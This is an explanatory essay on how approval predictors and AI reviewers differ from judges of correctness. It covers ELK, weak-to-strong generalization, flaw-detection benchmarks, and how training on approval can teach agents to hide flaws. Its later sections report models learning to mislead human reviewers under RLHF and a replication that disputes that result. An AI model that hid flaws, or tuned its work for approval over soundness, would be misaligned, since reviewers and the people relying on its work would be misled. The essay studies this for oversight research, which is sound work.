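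Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study the problem using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge each of the system's plans by the predicted video because the plans themselves can be too complicated to follow. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera may look excellent on video. Yet to predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent that the diamond is gone.

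The researchers want to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can give it correct answers only for simple cases that people understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit those answers equally well. The *direct translator* converts what the system represents about the room into human terms, and so reports what is true. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that.

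When the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes. If they never make mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss and the data cannot distinguish them. The difference can be large under log loss. A translator that gives the true answer with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6 on each mistaken label, whereas a simulator that confidently predicts the mistake has almost none. Testing both on a new set of human answers would favour the simulator for the same reason.

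In code review, the direct translator corresponds to correctness, $c(x)$, and the human simulator to human approval, $h(x)$. An approval predictor is supposed to be a human simulator, so it is working as intended when it gives a high score to a change with a flaw that reviewers miss. A problem arises if the company reads the score as a judgement of whether the change is sound.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to obtain labels that would separate the two. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool another person, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person might think of. The operator uses one, while the observer checks three others and sees no sign of tampering. The operator labels the result correctly but the observer would not, so a reporter that copies the observer now does badly. A company could do something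 similar in code review by asking engineers to write changes with hidden flaws.

A more capable human simulator could still fit these labels. It could imitate an observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities and therefore agrees with the operator. It would fail only on an attack that relies on something people do not understand, such as an unfamiliar way of corrupting a computer's memory, and the operator could not have created any examples of that. Using AI systems to improve people's understanding reduces the number of such attacks. Christiano and colleagues argue that this might not be enough, because training a model can discover useful regularities with fewer resources than any process that also explains them to people.

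They also consider changing the training objective to penalise complexity or computation time. This might favour the translator, but simulating a person could sometimes be simpler or faster than translating everything the system represents. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, where they did the work, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the things a person might believe.

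These counterexamples are meant to show only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues discard a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work with much more capable systems. They say that even when the human labels contain no mistakes, it is not obvious which reporter would result from training. Experiments are needed to find out for a particular model and data set.

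### Strong students with weak teachers

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and tested whether a much larger one could learn from it without copying all its mistakes. They had the correct answers, so they could check both models against them.

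They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

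If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the larger model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher.

Student models almost always outperformed the weaker models that taught them. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that teacher and a GPT-4 model trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, the share recovered could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the weakest teachers.

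The results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to approval prediction. A reward model predicts which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The correct labels in this task were themselves human preferences, so a perfect result would have meant matching human approval. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a student can avoid reproducing mistakes in those preferences.

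As in the log-loss argument, Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited training data, simply fitting the teacher's labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their students did better because the data was limited and training ended before they had learned all the teacher's errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but identifying that moment required the correct labels. Using agreement with the teacher to choose when to stop recovered only about a third of this gain.

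For the language tasks, the researchers modified the loss to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between models, but it helped less, or did harm, when the models were close in size. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations without the preferences. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR.

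Another of their experiments suggests that a model trained on flawed labels can still contain more accurate information than its answers show. The researchers used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the large model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time when fitted before the model had any training on the task, and 78% when fitted after the model had trained on the weak teacher's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract, although extracting them still required correct labels.

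Larger student models agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn against assuming that human reviewers are like small language models, so models that predict approval may not avoid reviewers' errors in the same way. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human text. Reviewers' errors should be easier to imitate than a small model's, because that text includes many reviews, arguments and approvals written by people who made them, while nothing in it describes the small model's errors.

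### Which errors a student keeps

Much of the later theory starts from the idea that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training includes stronger penalties against fitting noise, or its training stops early. It then studies a student without these advantages, which has the same set of possible solutions as its teacher and trains until it fully fits the labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes earlier findings that students gain more when they depart further from the teacher's labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy, and recommends using a teacher with well-calibrated probabilities and not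 training the student for too long.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a particularly clear account for a simple class of models. Let $f$ be the true answer and $f+e$ the teacher's label, so that $e$ is the teacher's error. The student can represent some patterns but not others. Write $e_{\parallel}$ for the part of the error that it can represent and $e_{\perp}$ for the rest, and write $f_{\perp}$ for the part of the truth that it cannot represent. The average squared errors are then

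$$\text{teacher: } \|e_{\parallel}\|^2+\|e_{\perp}\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \|f_{\perp}\|^2+\|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

The student inherits $e_{\parallel}$ in full and filters out $e_{\perp}$. It is more accurate than the teacher if the error it filters out is larger than the part of the truth it cannot represent. A student that could represent everything would miss none of the truth but filter out none of the error, so under squared error, as under log loss, it would be exactly as inaccurate as its teacher.

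In code review, a model cannot tell from a submission that the reviewer was tired, so it would tend to filter out mistakes caused by tiredness. But it can easily learn that reviewers trust long descriptions and neat formatting, and it would keep the resulting mistakes. Counting reviewers' errors therefore does not show how much they will harm the model. Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

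Li and Cai also show why a company cannot solve the problem by comparing reviewers, who are the model's teachers. Their disagreements reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the truth differs but each teacher gives the same labels in both. Training on the first teacher's labels makes the student worse than that teacher in one situation and better in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which situation is real.

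Correct labels can help choose between teachers. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of labels needed depends on the unresolved differences between the resulting students and does not grow with the size of the student's representation. This result assumes that the student responds linearly to its labels, which is not true of ordinary large language model training. It still suggests that a modest set of changes with known outcomes, including some that reviewers misjudged, could be more useful than many more reviewer verdicts.

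*Trust Functions* (2026) similarly uses a small set of correct labels to train a filter that predicts which of the weak teacher's labels are right. The strong student learns only from the labels that pass, and can then become the teacher for the next round. The filter uses the teacher's internal activity, which is available for a language model but not for a human reviewer. A company filtering human reviews would have to use weaker signals, such as who reviewed the change and how long they spent on it.

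AI systems have since improved the training methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The student model had only 4 billion parameters and the teacher only half a billion. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the resulting method on a production model. The agents also had a server to score their attempts. Nobody could run one for flaws that no reviewer can recognise, because calculating a PGR requires the correct answers.

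Most of this research assumes that the teacher's labels are flawed but the examples are otherwise representative. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses what happens when the teacher and the examples share the same systematic biases, as they may in practice. Code review could easily have this problem. If a team's experienced engineers write both the longest descriptions and the soundest code, both the reviewers and the model may learn to trust long descriptions.

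### Leaving the human labels out

Another approach is to ask a capable model about soundness directly and use no human verdicts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests such a method on a task at which models are much better than people. The task is to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five human annotators produced labels that were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples. The method reached 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, while prompting the model with the human labels did worse.

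The method works only if the model already has a clear concept of what it is being asked about. In a test designed to defeat the method, the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, and it did no better than chance. A model may well have a general concept of a bug, but it is less likely to have learned a particular company's rule about which customer records may leave which server, so that rule has to come from people or documents.

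*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) finds that all the methods it studies do worse when the examples contain a prominent feature other than the truth, because the model may track that feature instead. Combining several predictors helps in some cases but does not remove the problem. In code review, one such feature could be whether a change looks like something reviewers would approve. A company that asked a model whether a change was sound might then get a prediction of approval instead, and on tasks without correct labels it would have no direct way to notice.

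## How well automatic reviewers find flaws today

Researchers test automatic reviewers by measuring how often they reach the same verdict as people, or by giving them work with a known flaw and checking whether they find it. The first test shows how closely predicted approval matches human approval, and the second gives evidence about correctness. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so an "accuracy" figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

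### Agreement on research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models predict the preferences of AI safety researchers. They started from 93 human-written proposals for an Anthropic research fellowship. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what questions might have prompted these proposals, added some questions of their own, and generated 135 new proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner.

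Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside the discussion pair only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that researchers held with "strong" confidence after discussion. It was 49% after discussion when preferences at all confidence levels were included, and 59% for strong-confidence preferences from before discussion. The 68% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 65 comparisons.

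Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Researchers can clear up a misreading by talking, but they usually need an experiment to find out whether a technique generalises, and they can't settle by experiment how much novelty should count.

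The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference became the correct answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. For this estimate, they drew one outside researcher's score at random for each proposal and compared the two scores, which could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply to pairs chosen because the difference seemed clear, so researchers would probably agree less often on a typical pair.

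The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time. Almost none of the others scored clearly better than chance, and with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the two scores come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs.

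Some models did better when Baig and colleagues showed them examples of researchers' past preferences, but others did not. The models' written justifications often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked. An approval predictor could learn the same shortcut from a company's review records, which would help it predict verdicts but not judge the work.

### Predicting a conference's decision

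The AI Scientist, a system that takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper, includes an automated reviewer. The reviewer writes five independent reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision, much as a senior committee member does at a conference. Sakana AI, which developed the system, reports a balanced accuracy of 69% against thousands of real decisions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so a reviewer that accepted everything would score 50%.

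The score is close to the 66% agreement between people that the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports from a comparable study. The model's memory of past decisions does not seem to explain much of the score. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data.

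Agreement with a conference's accept-or-reject decisions cannot show whether an automatic reviewer finds flaws. If the conference accepted a paper because its reviewers missed an incorrect proof, rejecting it lowers the automatic reviewer's score. The score also leaves out the reasons for a decision, so a model could get credit for rejecting a paper over its small dataset even if it missed the error that invalidates the main claim. CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study* makes a similar objection to this measure. In the study, 45 scientists instead rated the correctness, significance and evidence of each criticism in AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals.

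### Planted flaws in experiment designs

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a flaw planted in an otherwise reasonable experiment. It began with papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special presentation. A language model extracted the details of one experiment from each paper, marked anything the paper left out as unspecified, and wrote up the experiment as a proposal. Other model calls checked the proposal against the paper. A model then planned one methodological flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. The typical proposal was about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text.

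In about a fifth of the pairs, the edit made the experiment vary a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which had caused the result. Other edits gave one method more tuning than the method it was compared with, or let a method use test data that should have been withheld.

Automatic checks removed a pair if the edited detail matched another experiment in the same paper, or if one experiment could satisfy both descriptions. They also removed pairs in which a reader would need the original paper to see the flaw, or in which the wording gave away the edited version. Ebadian and colleagues then dropped the pairs that were easy for a group of models. This left 1,858 pairs, so the scores cover only the harder pairs that the method produces.

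Models had to choose the more methodologically sound design in each pair. They saw each pair in both orders and received credit only if they chose the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored about a point higher, but its score uses Opus 5's answers for the 7.8% of items that Fable 5 declined to answer. When Ebadian and colleagues counted each order separately, so that guessing would score 50%, both models scored between 86% and 88%. So in most of Opus 5's failures, it chose correctly in only one of the two orders.

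Opus 5 could find planted flaws but scored near chance on TASTE at predicting which proposals experts prefer. This may be partly because a planted flaw is visible in the text, while a preference also depends on what a researcher values and expects.

An approval predictor usually has to score one artifact at a time, which is harder than choosing between two nearly identical designs. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had models rate each design alone from 0 to 100, three times, and counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average. Opus 5 was again the best model but scored only 68.8% on a sample of 1,000 pairs, compared with 86% to 88% when it saw both designs together and each order was scored separately. Guessing gives 50% on both tests. Even 68.8% may overstate how well the ratings would work as a filter, because a design only has to outscore its own damaged copy, whereas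 a fixed cut-off has to separate flawed designs on one topic from sound designs on another.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable judgements. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 items, including many that strong models had failed. After correcting for this selection, they estimate that 86% of the benchmark's items contain a real and consequential flaw (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). The checkers confirmed the flaw in only 66% of the items that three strong models had all failed. When they did not confirm a flaw, they mostly considered the edited design a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

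### Too many approvals, or too few

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses weaknesses in real submissions instead of planted ones. It contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed, without their results, from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Each proposal is labelled sound or unsound based on the soundness scores that reviewers gave the original paper. The benchmark includes only papers whose scores were close together and not middling. Because the labels come from reviewers, it partly measures agreement with people.

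Twelve models classified each proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with strict instructions to treat a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming a batch with equal numbers of sound and unsound proposals.

| | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are unsound |
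|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 45% |
| Strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 35% |

The strict prompt greatly reduced false approvals, but mainly because the models approved far fewer proposals overall. On average, it did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, as the gap between the two approval rates was 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the strict prompt, while the gap for Opus 4.6 widened from 25 points to 39.

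The models might have disagreed with the original reviewers because only the reviewers had seen the papers' results. Ho and colleagues therefore had twelve machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The study did not test Opus 5 or Fable 5, so the best current models may approve fewer.

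Severe flaws were much easier to catch. Ho and colleagues rewrote 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Unlike the general soundness labels, this test relies on a flaw that is known to be present. The result suggests that models can reject an obviously broken design even when they approve proposals with subtler problems.

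In a full paper, a reviewer also has to locate the error. *FLAWS* (2025) is a benchmark of 713 errors that a language model inserted into peer-reviewed papers, each undermining a key claim. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified 39.1% of the errors when it could list the ten passages most likely to contain the error. This is above the detection rates in the journal trials, but the errors were different, and at least nine of the ten passages don't contain the inserted error. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models might do considerably better.

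### Bugs that got through code review

Many evaluations of automatic code reviewers measure how well they agree with human reviewers. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), for example, tests whether they raise the same issues. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, argue that human comments are a poor standard because some are trivial remarks that developers accept for social reasons, and because reviewers also leave real problems unmentioned.

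Yang and colleagues collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the change that introduced it. Their 1,000 tasks come from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a reviewer caught the bug before the project merged the change, and in the other half, the bug was discovered only afterwards. The reviewing agent could explore the code but did not know that the change contained a bug. When only the five findings it ranked as most severe for each task were counted, an agent running Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered after merging.

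The 64.2% is encouraging because a company's review records would list all of those changes as approved, so a general model can evidently find many flaws that the records don't show. But Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs the agents found, not how often the agents objected to sound changes. The projects are also public, so a model may have seen some of the bugs or their fixes in training. On another 800 tasks from one company's private code, which no model could have seen, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a larger share of bugs that a reviewer can recognise only by knowing the rest of the project.

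*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist, a product that companies already use, on 174 changes that had each introduced a known bug into an open-source Python project. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the bugs, although the language models that judged its comments rated 78.0% of them as useful. A team that chose a reviewing tool by how helpful its comments seemed could easily miss how few bugs it found. Comments that did not identify a known bug were not necessarily wrong, since some may have pointed out real bugs that the benchmark did not list.

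The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found about a third of the bugs, less than half the rate that Yang and colleagues report for Opus 5. However, Pereira and colleagues' strongest systems ran on different models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and worked from the text of the change, without being able to search the project and run its code. The bugs also differed. All of Pereira and colleagues' bugs had gone uncaught until after merging, compared with only half of Yang and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues' tests also show rapid progress, with the overall detection rate rising from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, which was released about five months later.

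### Why models prefer a flawed design

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning in cases where the models chose the flawed design. One recurring mistake was to treat convention as evidence of validity. In one example, a model favoured the flawed design because it matched common practice in its field, and marked down the original as less standard. But a common procedure can still be wrong for a particular experiment. For instance, the dataset on which most papers compare methods may lack the only situations in which a mechanism matters, which would make it useless for testing that mechanism.

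Models also treated specific detail as a sign of rigour. One model identified that the flawed design leaked information through its image captions, but preferred it anyway because it disclosed the leak, while the original design left the procedure unspecified. The way the benchmark was built may have encouraged this error. The original designs omit the details that the published papers omitted, so an edit that fills a gap with a bad procedure can make the flawed version look more complete.

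These cues are often useful because careful researchers tend to describe their procedures in detail, and a standard method has usually survived some criticism. They mislead when a familiar or well-described step invalidates the experiment. Human reviewers probably rely on the same cues.

Some models repeated the flawed proposal's justification. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in code review, where agents sometimes accepted misleading change descriptions or code comments. The agents rarely ran the code to check. Opus 5 did so in 9.7% of its turns.

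In many cases, a model that chose the flawed design could explain the flaw when the same two designs were shown in the other order. For example, one model criticised a flawed design for leaving certain failures out of its results when the original design came first, but defended leaving them out when the order was reversed. Ebadian and colleagues examined 8,781 cases in which a model chose the original design in one order and the flawed design in the other. Another model compared the reasoning behind each correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning had identified the flaw and correctly explained why it mattered.

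### Telling the model that a flaw exists

Changing the question might help a model use knowledge it already has. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 of the harder pairs. They told the model that one of the two designs contained a deliberately planted flaw and asked which one, instead of asking which design was more sound. Both Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more accurate. Accuracy rose again when the prompt named the type of flaw. It also improved when the prompt didn't mention a planted flaw but gave the model separate critiques of the two designs, sorted by severity.

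Telling the model that a flaw exists changes its task without revealing which design contains the flaw or teaching the model anything about experimental methods. A model that has to choose the sounder design weighs all the strengths and weaknesses it finds, so several small advantages can outweigh a fatal flaw. Once it is told that there is a flaw to find, it can ignore the advantages and check which of the few differences between the designs would spoil the experiment. Many of the original misses therefore seem to come from how the model weighed information it already had. Results from naming the type of flaw are weaker evidence for this, because the name hints at what is wrong.

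Part of the improvement could be luck. Ebadian and colleagues selected the 896 pairs because at least one of three models had failed them, then retested two of those models. A second attempt with any prompt might succeed on some of the pairs a model had failed before. Luck would not easily explain why naming the type of flaw helped further.

A company can't honestly tell the model that every artifact contains a flaw, since most of the work in a batch may be sound. If it did, the model would probably report some flaws that weren't there, and the strict prompt in SoundnessBench shows how much sound work a suspicious reviewer can reject. It may be better to ask narrower questions, such as whether the experiment changes more than one factor or whether anyone used the test data for tuning, though someone would still have to check the answers.

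Changing the prompt can also be cheap. In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompts that encouraged agents to explore the project improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents together improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

Performance also depends on the model and how much it reasons, not only on the question it is asked. On a sample of Tampered ML, Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning effort matched or beat most other models at their best settings, with the same prompt. More reasoning improved every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested with adjustable effort, although the gains diminished. On TASTE, however, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

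### Prompted models and trained predictors

Nearly all of these results come from general models prompted to judge a piece of work. The results are only indirect evidence about trained approval predictors, because training on verdicts can teach a model to approve work with flaws that it would find if asked to look. Training could also teach a model standards that are hard to put into a prompt.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on past publication decisions to predict, from a short pitch for a study, which of four tiers of journal had published it. In management research, the best trained model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, and eleven general reasoning models averaged 31.1%. The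 trained models also tended to be more confident when they were right, so a company could act on the confident predictions and send the rest to people.

Training therefore gave a large advantage in predicting a field's verdicts. But Gong and colleagues had removed the methods and results from the pitches, leaving only the research question and its theoretical framing. So the model could predict where a study appeared without any information about whether the study was done properly.

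To test approval prediction in technical work directly, researchers could train a model on a company's past code reviews, then have it score both changes whose bugs were found only after merging and bug-free changes of similar size and type. If the model scored both groups equally high, it would have learned to miss the same kinds of bugs the reviewers missed.

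## What happens when work is selected or trained for approval

Training agents on a predictor's approval scores changes how they produce work, while filtering their work by those scores does not. If a company rewards its coding agents for high predicted approval, the agents can raise their scores by writing better code or by writing flawed code that looks sound. Researchers disagree about how often agents do the latter, partly because the best-known experiment had serious faults.

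### Filtering a batch

Suppose agents produce 1,000 artifacts (all figures here are invented). Of these, 700 are sound, 200 have flaws that reviewers usually notice, and 100 have flaws that reviewers usually miss. A predictor rejects 90% of the artifacts with noticeable flaws and accepts everything else.

| | Sound | Visible flaws | Blind-spot flaws | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
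| Before the filter | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 30% |
| After the filter | 700 | 20 | 100 | 820 | 14.6% |

The filter more than halves the share of flawed work. If the company would otherwise have used all 1,000 artifacts, this is a clear gain. But 100 of the 120 flawed artifacts that remain have flaws no reviewer would see, compared with 100 of the 300 before filtering. A perfect predictor of approval would also reject the 20 artifacts with visible flaws, leaving 800 artifacts of which 12.5% are flawed, the lowest share that better prediction can achieve.

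The company could easily overestimate how well the filter works. If its engineers checked all 820 artifacts and caught every visible flaw, they would find 20 and report a flaw rate of 2.4%, about a sixth of the true rate. The filter does harm if the company, trusting this figure, drops tests that would have caught some of the other 100.

About 85% of the work that passes is sound, and that share stays the same across batches as long as the agents keep producing the same mix of work. Repeated attempts and training can both change the mix.

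### Trying again until something passes

Many pipelines let an agent attempt a task several times and keep the attempt with the highest score. Suppose an agent cannot do a task, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the predictor. With sixteen attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 81%. Extra attempts raise the acceptance rate much less on tasks the agent does well, because most of that work would have passed anyway. As the number of attempts grows, the accepted work therefore includes more failures on hard tasks.

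*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect with a small language model that wrote sixteen programs for each of 120 programming problems. The model had not been trained for the judge's approval. The same model served as the judge, assessing the programs without running them, and hidden tests showed which ones worked. With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% and 27% passed the tests. When the judge picked the program it judged best from each sixteen, acceptance rose to about 88%, but the pass rate rose only to 29%.

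A company can limit this by capping the number of attempts. It can also record how many attempts the predictor rejected, and review a change that passed on the sixteenth try more carefully than one that passed on the first.

### What training adds

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes several attempts at a task, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An approval predictor can serve as the reward model. If a way of hiding a flaw happens to score well, training makes it more common, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

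In the example of 1,000 artifacts, suppose training removes all 200 visible flaws, but in a fraction $q$ of these cases the agents hide the flaw instead of fixing it. Every artifact now passes, and the share with flaws is

$$\frac{100+200q}{1000}$$

If the agents fix all 200, the share of flawed work is 10%, lower than with the filter. If they hide half of them, it is 20%. Training does worse than filtering once $q$ exceeds about 23%. If the agents fix nothing, 30% of the work is flawed, as it was before screening, but the predictor approves all the work.

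The value of $q$ depends on whether it is easier to learn to fix a flaw or to hide it. Adding a missing error check is probably easier than disguising its absence, but a timing bug may be easier to hide than to fix.

A company can also train on approval without meaning to. If it uses merged changes as examples for the next version of its coding agent, that agent learns from whatever reviewers approved, including the flaws they missed.

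### An experiment with human reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training misleads people. They trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

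For question answering, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based a substitute on a pilot study, in which reviewers often checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The substitute rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between one human and another.

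Thirty-five people then judged answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether the work came from before or after training. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
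|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false approval rate here is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. Wen and colleagues measured it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the 18.3-point increase for programs does not come from a different mix of problems.

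Reviewers also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. These programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of its reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and was clear enough for a reviewer to find the error.

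Wen and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that rewarded actual correctness. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less. This supports their explanation that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong work more convincing.

### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the ICLR conference's 2026 blog track, reports major bugs in that paper's code. In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. The code also cut the passages so short that the model answering the question lacked the information it needed in about 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the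 time.

They then repaired one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward. They used a newer model that could read the whole passage, gave the passage to the reward model too, and prompted the answering model to reason first. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%, the level of chance. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompt may therefore explain part of the improvement.

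The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be another reason reviewers found them hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human studies.

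Wen and colleagues said the limited information was deliberate, because real reviewers also work with limits. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a hurried reviewer may well skip a long document, but it does not explain why the model answering the question should also lack the document.

Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how often models mislead people when companies train on annotators' judgements, and they think the bugs probably inflated the reported effects.

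The programming study still shows that reviewers accepted more wrong programs after training, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training. The question-answering results mainly show what can happen when a reward model lacks the evidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The cause can be a bug, or a blind spot that better engineering of the pipeline would not remove. The repaired experiment is encouraging for a company whose reviewers can recognise good work when they have the relevant information. Such a company should make sure its predictor is given the whole change and the code around it before using the score as a reward.

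### Training on approval outside that experiment

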